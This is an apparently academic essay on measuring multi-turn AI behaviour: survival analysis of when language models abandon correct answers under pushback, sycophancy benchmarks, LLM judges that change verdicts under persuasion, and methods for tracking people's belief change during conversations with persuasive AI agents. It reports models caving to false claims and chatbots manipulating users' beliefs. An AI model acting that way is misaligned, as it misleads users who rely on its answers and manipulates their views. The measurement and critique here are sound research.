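Li and colleagues applied survival analysis to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They started from 700 questions in 39 subjects and kept the conversations in which the model's first answer was right. They then challenged the answer in up to eight follow-up messages, for instance by asking whether the model was sure, claiming to be an expert, or saying that most people disagree. They measured how many turns passed before the first wrong answer. Survival analysis can include a conversation with no wrong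 answer as one that lasted at least eight turns, without assuming that the model failed at turn nine.

Li and colleagues also measured how far each message moved in meaning from the previous one. Failures were much more common after a big jump, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. But a large total distance over a conversation was associated with longer survival, and they conclude that models adapt to gradual change. That conclusion looks shaky, because they also report that the quarter of conversations with the largest totals had a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with 7.8 or more for low-risk conversations. Both results could be true if a large total is associated with longer survival only after adjusting for the size of individual jumps, but then a large total on its own is a warning sign. The challenges were also stock messages, so the size of a jump may mostly reflect which message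 followed which.

One can also turn the survival curve into a warning system. The probability that a conversation that is intact at turn $t$ will fail within the next two turns is

$$1 - \frac{S(t+2)}{S(t)}$$

which is just under 10% when the hazard is 5%. Li and colleagues set off an alert whenever their model's estimate of this risk passed a threshold. In 140 test conversations, they got an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, typically two turns ahead, and a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that didn't. They ran this on finished conversations, so it is unclear whether anyone could use the warning to prevent the failure.

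### A lapse at turn 3 and a failure at turn 6

Survival analysis of this kind stops at the first wrong answer. That suits an agent that might send money to the wrong account, but it ignores what a model does after a mistake. Here are two invented sequences of six answers.

| | Answers at turns 1 to 6 | First failure | Right at the last turn | Share of turns right | Longest unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
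| Model A | right, right, wrong, right, right, right | turn 3 | yes | 5/6 | 3 |
| Model B | right, right, right, right, right, wrong | turn 6 | no | 5/6 | 5 |

Both models have the same share of right answers, but Model B looks better by first failure and Model A by final accuracy. Final accuracy matters most for a student who writes down only what the tutor says at the end, while every turn matters for a patient who takes a pill after each answer. Six turns are too few to tell whether Model B would have recovered at turn 7.

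In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) report several of these measures. They tested ten models in long conversations where a simulated user kept adding, changing and dropping instructions, and ended each conversation after three failures in a row. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 did best, averaging 19.3 turns per conversation, 14.1 of which followed every instruction. Its longest run of such turns averaged only 8.8. After a failed turn, it got the next one right 29% of the time, compared with 27.5% for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

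Ending each conversation after three consecutive failures lowers the recovery figures, but GPT-5's failures also seem to cluster. It failed 27% of its turns, and if those failures had been independent, it would have taken about 68 turns on average to get three in a row, rather than 19. The failures may cluster because the model repeatedly breaks instructions that stay in force, or because some conversations are harder throughout. Either way, the 27% average doesn't show that users typically get a long stretch of mostly successful turns followed by several failures close together.

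### Pressing a model to give up a right answer

A model under pressure may write a polite reply that seems to agree with the user but still give the right answer when asked directly, or the reverse. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) therefore checked the answer separately by asking the model the original question again after each persuasive message and allowing only "yes" or "no". They left this exchange out of the conversation, so the model had no record of it at the next turn. Researchers can't do this with people, who would remember the question.

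They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, and up to four persuasive messages written by GPT-4o. Their Misinformed Rate is the share of questions that the model first answered correctly and then, by turn $n$, got wrong:

$$MR@n = \frac{1}{N}\,\left|\{i : \hat{y}_i^{(0)} = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_i^{(n)} \neq y_i\}\right|$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer to question $i$ and $\hat{y}_i^{(n)}$ is the model's answer after $n$ messages. Robustness is 100% minus the rate after four messages. Averaged over the three subjects, it was 72% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for Qwen 2.5-7B, 33% for the much larger Qwen 2.5-72B, and under 4% for Llama 3.2-3B, which usually changed its answer after the first message. Robustness was lowest on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 84% on general knowledge but 43% on medicine.

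The rate divides by all $N$ questions, including those the model got wrong from the start. A model that first answers half the questions correctly and then abandons all of those answers therefore has the same robustness, 50%, as a model that first answers every question correctly and then abandons half of its answers. Huang and colleagues also report the average turn at which models changed their answers. For GPT-4o-mini on hate speech, this average is 5.3, but the last possible change was at turn 5, so conversations with no change must have counted as turn 6. As a result, the average mixes how often the model changed its answer with how soon it did so, a problem that survival analysis avoids.

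When Huang and colleagues had the models state their confidence along with each answer, robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by almost 19 points on average, while Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B mostly became more robust.

A model could also score high on robustness by never changing its answers. To separate robustness from stubbornness, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called DuET-PD. After the model answers a multiple-choice question, it receives three messages supporting a wrong answer if it was right, or the right answer if it was wrong. As in the study by Huang and colleagues, the checks on the model's answer are not part of the conversation. The table gives the results for questions on professional subjects such as law and health. The last column is the share of wrong answers corrected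 minus the share of right answers given up.

| Model | Right before any pressure | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 85.3% | 34 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 71.3% | 96.4% | 25 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to resist | 36.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to resist and to accept corrections | 37.5% | 73.5% | 89.4% | 16 points |

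Llama-3.1-8B accepts nearly everything, true or false. Training it only to resist made it reject nearly everything, which would have looked like a great success if judged by the Misinformed Rate alone. The difference between how often a model drops wrong answers and how often it drops right ones is a better guide. It is still rough, because the two percentages come from different questions. A model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong, so it would drop them more readily even if it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one.

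Tan and colleagues' headline figure is that GPT-4o answered only 27.3% of questions correctly after three misleading messages. They also describe this as the share of cases in which it kept its correct answer, which makes the model look worse than it was, because it started with 55.9% right and kept about half of those. The Misinformed Rate for the same result would be 28.5%.

*Jagged Judges*, a Meta study from August 2026, challenged newer models for longer. The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1. Each acted as an LLM judge, deciding, for instance, whether a person or a machine had written a text, and then faced ten turns of challenges to its verdict. The table shows the share of verdicts that had changed, for verdicts with two options and for ratings from 1 to 5. A rating counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

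| Kind of pressure | Two options, turn 1 | Two options, turn 10 | Five-point scale, turn 1 | Five-point scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt, repeated | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| False claim that other reviewers disagree, repeated | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Repeating one mild challenge had little further effect after the second turn, and the false consensus stopped working around the fourth. The adaptive persuader kept changing more verdicts up to the tenth turn, so a test of three or four turns would have underestimated it. The study's headline figure for this persuader, 62% to 91%, is higher than the table's, possibly because it counts every verdict that changed at some point, including those that changed back, while the table counts only those that were still changed at the final turn.

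These rates are high partly because the researchers chose borderline items. On an unselected sample from one of the datasets, rates were 5 to 13 points lower for scripted challenges but about the same for the adaptive persuader.

*Jagged Judges* also reports that most verdict changes under pressure moved away from the correct label, 56% to 63% of them under scripted challenges and 70% under the adaptive persuader. The challenges always argued against the judge's first verdict, whether it was right or wrong. If a judge starts out right on 60% of two-option items and then switches verdicts at random, 60% of the changes will be for the worse. So the figures suggest that the judges couldn't tell when a challenge was justified, but they don't show that pressure works better against correct verdicts than against wrong ones.

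As a baseline, the researchers also asked each judge the same thing again without a challenge, or with trivial changes such as a string of random characters in the instructions. Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Models that were steady in this test were not always steady under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts of the nine models without a challenge, at 2%, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure, which made it the fourth easiest to persuade.

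## Measuring belief change turn by turn

People remember being asked a question, so researchers can't keep it out of the conversation as Huang and colleagues did with language models. To track a person's opinion, they can ask during the conversation anyway or infer the opinion from what the person writes.

### Collecting the ratings

Moore and colleagues put the question into the conversation. A participant first answers "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuader then sends two to four short sentences, the participant answers the same question again and writes back, and this repeats, usually for four turns. One more rating follows at the end. If $b_t$ is the rating after the persuader's message number $t$, and there are $T$ messages, the belief trajectory is

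$$(b_{\text{pre}},\ b_1,\ b_2,\ \dots,\ b_T,\ b_{\text{post}})$$

The timing of the question affects what a rating measures. Participants give a rating when they receive each message, before they reply, so the effect of a thought they have while typing the reply appears only in the next rating, mixed with the effect of the next message. The persuader sends nothing between $b_T$ and $b_{\text{post}}$, so the difference between them is a rough measure of how much ratings change without a new message.

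The spacing of the questions also affects what they can measure. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 adults in Italy held four weekly conversations of ten turns each with a language model about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their views. This gave four ratings in about a month, compared with six in ten minutes for a four-turn conversation in the other design. The weekly ratings can show whether the influence people report grows or shrinks between sessions, but not which of the ten turns it came from. They also don't record the direction of the change, so someone who reacted against the model and adopted the opposite view could truthfully give a high rating.

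### Buttons, dials and ratings

Moore and colleagues trace their method to real-time response measurement, which political communication researchers have long used to record an audience's reactions during a broadcast. According to *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages* (Maier, 2013), Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues developed the technique in the United States in the 1930s. They gave radio listeners two buttons, one for a good impression and one for a bad one. Later systems often use a dial, typically with seven positions. A computer logs the signals second by second, and researchers match them to the recording.

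Maier's example is a televised debate before the 2005 German election. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, asked about his wife's role in the campaign, finished his answer by saying that he loved her. Journalists speculated about how this affected voters, and many experts and politicians thought the effect was strong. An experiment that compares people who saw the debate with people who didn't can show whether the whole debate changed opinions, but it can't isolate the effect of one sentence. The second-by-second data could, and they showed that the declaration made no particular impression on viewers.

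A button springs back after each press, so its log shows when a viewer felt strongly enough to press it. A dial stays where the viewer left it, which gives a value for every second, but a dial that doesn't move may mean either that the viewer's opinion is steady or that they have stopped paying attention to the dial. When researchers used both devices for the same debate in 2002, the two series had a correlation of 0.39, rising to at most 0.69 in key passages. Maier takes this as a sign that both devices are reliable. The evidence is modest, since at a correlation of 0.39 one series accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other, although perfect agreement shouldn't be expected from such different devices.

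Operating a device can also interfere with listening. In Maier's experiments, people who used a dial or buttons during a heated exchange between candidates had more trouble remembering what was said. During a calm exchange, the devices made no difference. Participants reported hardly any distraction in either case, so asking people whether a measurement distracted them isn't a good check.

Ratings after each turn can measure belief, which dials and buttons do not. A dial records whether a viewer likes what a candidate is saying. A viewer can enjoy a witty attack on the traffic charge and still want the charge, so researchers who use dials need a separate questionnaire to find out whether anyone's opinion changed, and then have to connect the answers to the dial readings. Moore and colleagues ask about belief in one stated proposition, on the same scale before, during and after the conversation,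 so the changes from one rating to the next add up exactly to the persuasion delta.

Reactions are harder to trace to a specific argument in a chat than in a broadcast. Everybody watching a debate hears the same sentence at the same second, so researchers can attribute the average reaction at that second to that sentence. An agent adapts to each person, so at the third turn one resident may be reading about bus fares and another about asthma, and the average rating after that turn mixes reactions to both. To connect a change with an argument, researchers have to label the messages one by one. They also have far fewer readings, because a 90-minute debate yields 5,400 seconds of dial data and a four-turn conversation yields only a handful of ratings.

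A full set of trajectories is hard to take in, so researchers have nearly always averaged dial data over viewers, over time or both. Broadcasters also use averages. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, describes how televised debates in several countries have included an aggregate plot of a focus group's dials. Averaging over time loses the order of events, and Maier points out that it also gives each moment the same weight. Viewers' average dial settings match their later verdict on who won the debate closely but not perfectly, apparently because some passages matter more than others when people make up their minds. Summarizing a belief trajectory also requires choosing how much weight to give each moment.

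### Four ways to gain 20 points

In this invented example, an agent tries to persuade four residents to support the traffic charge. Each resident's rating starts at 40 and ends at 60, so the persuasion delta is +20 for each. For simplicity, the final rating equals the rating after the fourth turn.

| Trace | Initial rating, then four turns | Mean displacement | Final shift ÷ peak shift | Reversals | Turns moving the persuader's way |
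|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 12.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Early jump | 40, 70, 66, 62, 60 | 24.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Late jump | 40, 40, 40, 40, 60 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Unstable | 40, 62, 38, 64, 60 | 16 | 0.83 | 3 | 2 of 4 |

The four summaries are illustrations, and none of them is an established standard. They all start from the displacement at each turn, which is the distance from the initial rating, signed in the same way as the persuasion delta:

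$$d_t = (b_t - b_{\text{pre}}) \cdot s$$

The summaries rank the traces differently. The early jump ranks first by mean displacement but last by the ratio of final to peak shift, while the late jump ranks last by mean displacement and ties for first by that ratio. An evaluator who picks a summary after seeing the data can therefore make almost any of these agents look best.

**Mean displacement** is the average of $d_t$ over the turns. For the early jump, it is (30 + 26 + 22 + 20) / 4 = 24.5. It measures how far from the starting point the person was during the conversation as a whole. Because a change at the first turn also raises every later rating, early changes count for more. If $\delta_k$ is the change at turn $k$, then over four turns

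$$\bar{d} = \delta_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\delta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_3 + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta_4$$

Under mean displacement, the late jump of 20 points counts as only 5. This weighting is reasonable if the person might act at any moment, for instance by clicking a donation link that stays on the screen. It makes less sense if the only decision comes after the conversation. Different paths can also have the same mean displacement. A resident whose trace is 40, 40, 55, 55, 60 has a mean displacement of 12.5, the same as for the steady trace.

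**Final shift divided by peak shift** is the fraction of the largest movement that remained at the end. The early jump peaked at +30 and finished at +20, so its ratio is 0.67. The ratio doesn't measure the size of the movement, so a resident who gains 2 points and keeps them has a ratio of 1. It has no sensible value for someone who never moved towards the persuader.

The peak is also the highest of several imprecise ratings, so it is biased upwards for the same reason that the best of twenty persuaders looks better than it is. Suppose a resident's real opinion rises by 20 points at the first turn and stays there, and each later rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of four such ratings will be about 5 points too high on average. The measured peak shift will then be about 25 points and the ratio about 0.8, even though the resident's opinion hasn't faded.

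An effect with a ratio of 1 may still fade. The late jump scores 1 because the conversation ended before the rating could fall, so only a later measurement could show whether the change lasted.

**Reversals** are changes of direction. The unstable trace has three because it goes up, down, up and down again. This count ignores size, so a one-point drop counts as much as a 24-point drop. It is also very sensitive to noise. If a resident's opinion never changes and all five ratings differ only by random error, each of the three middle ratings has a two-in-three chance of being higher than both its neighbors or lower than both. That person will show two reversals on average, more than the early jump shows. Evaluators can ignore changes below a threshold such as 5 points, but this also removes the early jump's one reversal, because it lost its 10 points in steps of 4, 4 and 2.

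**The share of turns moving the persuader's way** is the easiest of the four measures to explain, but it leaves out the most information. The early jump and the late jump both score 1 of 4, although the resident with the early jump spent the whole conversation above the starting point and the resident with the late jump spent nearly all of it at the starting point. The unstable trace scores 2 of 4, which random error alone would also produce on average.

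To estimate the noise, researchers can have a control group chat about dogs and rate the traffic charge after every turn. The group's trajectories show how many reversals and how much displacement to expect when nobody is arguing for the charge. With five ratings per person, researchers can also publish every trajectory, so readers can summarize them as they like.

### Two groups of people

Moore and colleagues built a web platform called PersuasionTrace to collect belief trajectories, and used it between January and May 2026 with English speakers in the United States. GPT-5 was the persuader. The data come from 255 participants in five groups, who each completed one round.

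| Group | Rounds | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | The conversation was about an unrelated, non-political topic |
| Standard | 32 | Text, four turns, a ready-made proposition |
| Personal | 106 | A decision from the participant's own life, 2 to 10 turns |
| Audio | 24 | Participants could speak, and heard the replies |
| Related beliefs | 84 | Participants also rated several connected beliefs before and after |

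For the personal group, GPT-4.1 rephrased each participant's decision as a statement, such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role."

The standard, personal and audio groups all had clearly higher persuasion deltas than the control group. After correction for three comparisons, the largest p-value was 0.002. However, the control group had only nine people, and Moore and colleagues warn that they recruited some groups at different times, which makes comparisons between groups less certain. The test also uses only the first and last ratings, so the ratings in between did not affect the result.

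The turn-by-turn ratings are most useful in an analysis of the 84 people in the related-beliefs group, who all discussed the statement "Social media are making people stupid." Moore and colleagues sorted their trajectories into two clusters with k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of clusters so that each item lies close to its cluster's average. One cluster has 44 people with a mean end shift of 0.039, and the other has 40 people with a mean end shift of 0.437. These shifts appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make them about 4 and 44 points out of 100. People in the first cluster hardly moved at any turn. People in the second moved a lot early on, much like the early jump in the invented example, then drifted partway back and settled.

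If the two clusters are real, the mean shift over all 84 people, about 23 points, describes neither of them.

But k-means returns two clusters whenever it is set to find two, even if people vary smoothly from unmoved to strongly moved. Splitting a single bell curve with a mean of 23 points and a standard deviation of 25 down the middle would give halves averaging about 3 and 43 points, very close to the published figures. The spread within the clusters is better evidence than their averages. In the bell-curve case, more than a third of the lower half would have moved away from the persuader, whereas Moore and colleagues describe their low-shift cluster as staying near zero. That favors a real group of unmoved people, though 84 participants and one statement are limited evidence.

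Moore and colleagues also caution that overall movement largely drives the clusters. The procedure mostly separated people who changed their ratings a lot from people who didn't, and the persuasion delta could have done much of that without any ratings during the conversation. They say researchers will need larger datasets to distinguish subtler differences in how beliefs move within a conversation.

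The trajectory of someone who barely moved has no meaningful shape. Suppose a resident goes 40, 43, 39, 42, 41. If we divide each displacement by the final shift of 1 point, to compare the shape with other people's, we get 3, −1, 2 and 1. These large swings are almost entirely noise. Without the 44 people who hardly moved, only 40 are left for studying shapes. If half a dozen shapes are common, that is six or seven people per shape. The early rise and partial return is also an average over these 40. It may describe most of them, or it may combine some people who jumped and stayed with others who jumped and went all the way back.

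The amount of room on the scale probably matters too. People with a higher initial rating were more likely to be in the high-shift cluster, and 54 of the 84 started at 65 or above. The persuader argued against the statement with all of those people. Someone who starts at 95 can fall by 95 points, but someone who starts at 55 can fall by only 55. Dividing each shift by the room available would show how much of the difference remains. (The persuader's emotional language was also associated with larger shifts, but a correlation like that doesn't settle what caused them.)

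The ratings give researchers a reason to look at the start of the conversation. If most of the belief change happens early, an evaluator who wants to know why people changed their minds should begin with the opening messages, and a persuader may gain little from a longer conversation. Measuring beliefs only before and after the conversation couldn't have suggested either point.

### Reading opinions from messages

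Repeatedly asking people for their opinions interrupts them and may encourage them to keep their answers steady. The alternative is to infer how their opinions change from the conversation. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people and had some of them debate a controversial topic with GPT-4o, which argued against their initial opinion. Participants rated their opinions only before and after. To track changes in between, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare each of a participant's messages with the next and label the step as a move toward agreement, toward disagreement, or no change.

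The conversations had little effect on participants' opinion ratings. Ratings moved by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, or 0.93 if the chatbot had personal information about the participant, compared with 0.75 in the control group. Neither change was clearly larger than the control group's. The messages, however, showed frequent changes of position early in the conversation and fewer later. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people were more flexible at first, even if they ended up reaffirming their original opinion.

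That may be true, but the two results contrast less than they seem to. The control group read a written statement against their opinion and could search the web, so the comparison shows only that chatting changed opinions no more than reading did. The ratings also count movement in either direction as change. If the chatbot persuaded some people while people in the control group became more certain of their original opinions by the same amount, the averages would be equal. A persuasion delta would have distinguished the two because its sign shows the direction of change.

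The labels have problems too. Three of the researchers checked a sample of them and agreed with about 90%, which is good for a task like this. But when real changes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as with LLM judges that look for rare faults. If only one late turn in twenty contained a real change, a 10% error rate would make about two thirds of the reported changes wrong. The classifier may also mistake politeness for a change of belief, since people often write "that's a fair point" before disagreeing. The later turns come only from people who kept talking. Participants had to send at least five messages, while the longest conversation ran to 25 turns, so part of the decline may be due to which participants stayed.

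Studies that label positions turn by turn also need to report the starting position. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) applies the method to conversations in which the targets are language models. An LLM judge classified the target's position at each of five turns as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal, in 289 conversations. When the simulated user held an opinion and asked directly for the model's view, the model drifted toward the user's side in 51% of conversations, compared with 36% when the user took an indirect approach. Yet the indirect approach produced more agreement with the user overall. Under direct questioning, models typically began by saying that they had no personal opinions and then gradually gave in, which counts as drift. Measuring drift alone misses models that side with the user in their first reply, because they are already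 on the user's side.

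## What caused a change in the ratings

Ben's rating rose from 40 to 56 right after his agent's opening message, which compared journey times. The comparison may have caused the rise, but Ben may also have placed the slider carelessly the first time, or thought harder about the charge because he was asked again. If the rise had come at the third turn, his own earlier replies would have influenced the agent's message just before it. Knowing when a rating changed rules out the messages Ben hadn't yet read as causes, but it rules out little else.

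### Noise that looks like persuasion

A rating reflects what a person believes plus some random error. *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization*, a study of small groups discussing US fiscal policy, therefore defines persuasion as a change in the systematic part of a preference, separate from measurement error. The persuasion delta includes both that change and the error. Usually the error only makes results less precise, because errors cancel out over many people. They don't cancel out when the side the persuader takes depends on the first rating, as in the experiments of Moore and colleagues.

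Suppose a resident's true belief is exactly 50, the point at which the persuader switches sides, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she happens to answer 58, the agent argues against the charge, her next rating is 50 on average, and the delta is +8. If she happens to answer 42, the agent argues for the charge, her next rating is again 50 on average, and the delta is again +8. With $e_{\text{pre}}$ as the error in the first rating, the expected delta without any persuasion is

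$$E|e_{\text{pre}}| = 10\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 8$$

This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The bias is largest for undecided people. For a true belief $\mu$ and an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $2\sigma\,\varphi\big((50-\mu)/\sigma\big)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. That gives about 5 points for a resident at 60 and 1 point for a resident at 70. The bias is smaller at 70 because the agent opposes the charge whether the resident's first rating is a little too high or a little too low, so these errors cancel. If true beliefs are spread evenly over the scale, the average bias is about 2 points.

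Ratings after every turn don't help here. Each later rating has a fresh error, so the undecided resident's expected displacement is +8 at the first turn and every turn after. This looks like the lasting effect of a strong opening message. Moore and colleagues' high-shift group also moved early, although noise of this size couldn't account for most of its 44 points.

A control group removes the bias if researchers apply the same rule to it. Undecided people who chat about dogs also have an expected delta of +8, so the expected difference between the groups is zero. But that difference can't be more precise than the control group's average. Moore and colleagues had nine people in their control group. With that many people and the errors assumed above, the average has a standard error of about 4 points.

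An entry requirement can also cause regression to the mean. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories and included only people who rated their belief in one at or above the midpoint. Some will have qualified only because their rating was too high by chance. In the second experiment, though, people who met the requirement and then discussed something unrelated lowered their belief by only 1.4 points. This control group's change stayed near zero across the range of starting beliefs, while the persuasive conversations reduced belief across nearly all of it, including among the strongest believers. The drop among strong believers wouldn't rule out regression to the mean without the control group, since the highest ratings are the most likely to contain a large upward error.

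Control groups' ratings can change much more than this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) compared models on 835 people. Attitudes changed by an average of 0.055 on the study's scale in the GPT-4 group and 0.056 in the neutral control group, so without the control, GPT-4 might have seemed modestly persuasive. The change was 0.185 with a model that had two rounds of persuasion training, but the control group's change was nearly a third as large. Researchers don't need to know why the control group changed, as long as the cause affects all the groups equally.

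Researchers can also prevent the bias. If a coin toss decides which side the agent takes, the error in the first rating averages out. But some residents who start at 95 will then hear arguments for what they already believe, and their ratings can barely rise. Alternatively, researchers can ask for two initial ratings, using one to choose the side and the other as the baseline. This works only if the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, but someone who remembers answering 58 may well answer 58 again.

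### The effect of asking

Repeating questions could distort the results in either direction. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (2023) describes two competing predictions, that effects will shrink because people want to seem consistent, or that they will grow because people are asked again.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs in six survey experiments and found no significant difference between effects measured with and without an earlier question. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reported a much larger test, in which 13,163 American adults took part in six well-known experiments. For each person, the researchers randomly chose which experiments would measure the outcome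 once and which twice. Repeated measurement made the effects about 20% smaller on average (95% interval: 11.5% to 28.5%). In one sample, for example, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers asked only afterward, and by 0.068 when they also asked before.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because it roughly halved the standard errors. Achieving the same precision by asking once would take about four times as many people. Whether the added precision outweighs the bias from asking twice depends on the size of the study. Suppose an agent's true effect is 9 points and asking twice shrinks the measured effect to 7.2. In a study where asking once gives a standard error of 3 points, asking twice lowers the typical total error from 3 points to about 2.3. In a larger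 study, where asking once gives a standard error of 1 point, asking twice raises the typical total error from 1 point to about 1.9.

Jordan and colleagues found that the distortion hardly depended on how far apart the two measurements were, although one might expect it to be worse when the questions come close together, as they do in a conversation. They varied the amount of other material between the measurements from nothing to about 20 survey items, and if anything, the shrinkage was slightly greater when the questions were further apart. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, used distractor questions at the start to reduce short-term priming.

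The shrinkage was concentrated among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, so consistency is a plausible reason for it. Jordan and colleagues caution against relying on this comparison. The treatment affects who reports correctly, so the two sets of people are no longer random groups.

All of this concerns one extra question, but a four-turn conversation with a rating at each turn adds four more. Researchers could measure their effect by randomly assigning some people to answer at every turn and others only before and after, in both persuasive and control conversations. If the extra questions make people stick to their earlier answers, the gap in ratings between the persuasive and control conversations will be smaller among people who answered at every turn.

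A small pilot can't show whether asking the questions changes the effect being measured. If the questions shrink a 9-point effect by 20%, and individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment with four equal groups would need about 15,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An easier precaution is to ask each person one extra question, at a randomly chosen turn. This still shows how the average rating changes over the conversation, but not how each person's rating changes, so it can't identify types of people whose ratings change in different ways.

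Researchers could also avoid repetition by asking people, once, how the conversation changed their minds. Carrillo and colleagues asked a similar question each week in Italy. However, people may answer a different question from the one asked. Someone who likes the traffic charge may say the agent made her more favorable just to express her support. In a counterfactual format, researchers instead ask what she thinks now and what she would have thought without the conversation, then take the difference. Moore and colleagues recommend this format as less biased, but give no figure for the improvement. It still depends on people knowing what changed their minds. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments, half of the people whose answers had changed said their views had stayed about the same.

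### Tactics that follow the target's replies

Researchers can use trajectories and transcripts to see which tactics correlate with persuasion. Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate each of the persuader's messages from 0 to 2 on Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: logos (facts and reasoning), pathos (emotion) and ethos (the speaker's authority or credibility). They averaged the ratings over each conversation, then used the averages and each person's initial belief to predict the persuasion delta of the 32 people in their standard group.

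More ethos was associated with less persuasion (b = −0.097, p = 0.048). If these deltas are also on a scale from 0 to 1, conversations with one standard deviation more ethos had deltas about 10 points lower. The coefficient for logos was nearly the same (−0.091, p = 0.112), so the data don't show that appeals to authority backfire while appeals to reasoning don't. Moore and colleagues don't report a correction for testing three appeals at once, and the ethos result would not be significant after one. Ethos had no clear association with persuasion in their group of 84 people, where emotional language was associated with larger shifts. But the negative association recurred in 750 debates from an earlier study (p = 0.031), so it may be real. Moore and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

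Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that appeals to authority put people off, because the agent chooses its tactics after reading the replies. As an invented example, suppose the agent appeals to authority when a resident resists. Half of the 200 residents are open to persuasion, half are stubborn, and an appeal to authority adds 2 points for everyone.

| | Open residents | Stubborn residents | Average change |
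|---|---|---|---|
| With an appeal to authority | 20 people, +22 | 80 people, +6 | +9.2 |
| Without | 80 people, +20 | 20 people, +4 | +16.8 |

The tactic helps with both kinds of resident, yet it seems to cost nearly 8 points.

Linking each message to the next change in the rating doesn't remove this problem, because the person's previous reply affects both the agent's choice of tactic and how the rating is likely to change. Adjusting for the previous rating only partly helps, because two residents with a rating of 45 may have written very different replies, which the agent reads. The adjustment can also make estimates of earlier messages' effects worse. The tactic at turn 2 affects the rating after that turn, which then influences the tactic at turn 3. Holding that rating constant therefore hides some of the effect of the message at turn 2.

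Participants' replies are hard to interpret. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) matched the replies of 238 people to their belief changes and found that those who went along with a manipulative AI more often moved further toward its goal (r = 0.28). Going along may make people easier to persuade, or people may go along because they have already been persuaded. The paper notes that participants chose their own replies, so the correlation isn't evidence of a cause.

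The order of tactics also makes it hard to tell which tactic changed the ratings. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a trained persuader that opened with a question about the other side's concerns in roughly 80% of conversations and saved most of its concrete plans for the middle turns. If ratings tend to jump at the first turn, an analysis of tactics will attribute the jump to opening questions, even if part of it is regression to the mean.

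Randomly assigning tactics ensures that they don't depend on the person's replies. The simplest way to do this is to assign one strategy to a whole conversation. *Just the Facts* included a condition without facts, in which belief barely fell. This is much stronger evidence that facts matter than a correlation would be. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared several strategies in this way and found that a combination of them was the most effective at getting people to sign petitions. These comparisons show which instructions work, but they don't show which turn in the conversation had the effect.

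Not every analysis of data from a randomised trial can show causation. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) randomly assigned parents to study arms to test how chatbots affected their intention to vaccinate their children against HPV. An additional analysis used a language model to rate the conversations for 23 persuasion strategies and related these ratings to the parents' intentions. This analysis is correlational because the trial randomised which parents got a chatbot, but not what the chatbot wrote to each of them.

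To learn what a tactic does at a given turn, researchers can borrow the micro-randomised trial from mobile health. There, an app decides at random, many times a day, whether to send each user a prompt such as a suggestion to take a walk. In a persuasion study, the software would toss a coin before every message. On heads, it would tell the agent to appeal to authority in its next message, and on tails, to avoid doing so. The agent would still answer what the person had just written. If $A_t$ is 1 for heads at turn $t$, and $d_t$ is the displacement in the persuader's direction, the effect of the instruction is

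$$E[d_t \mid A_t = 1] - E[d_t \mid A_t = 0]$$

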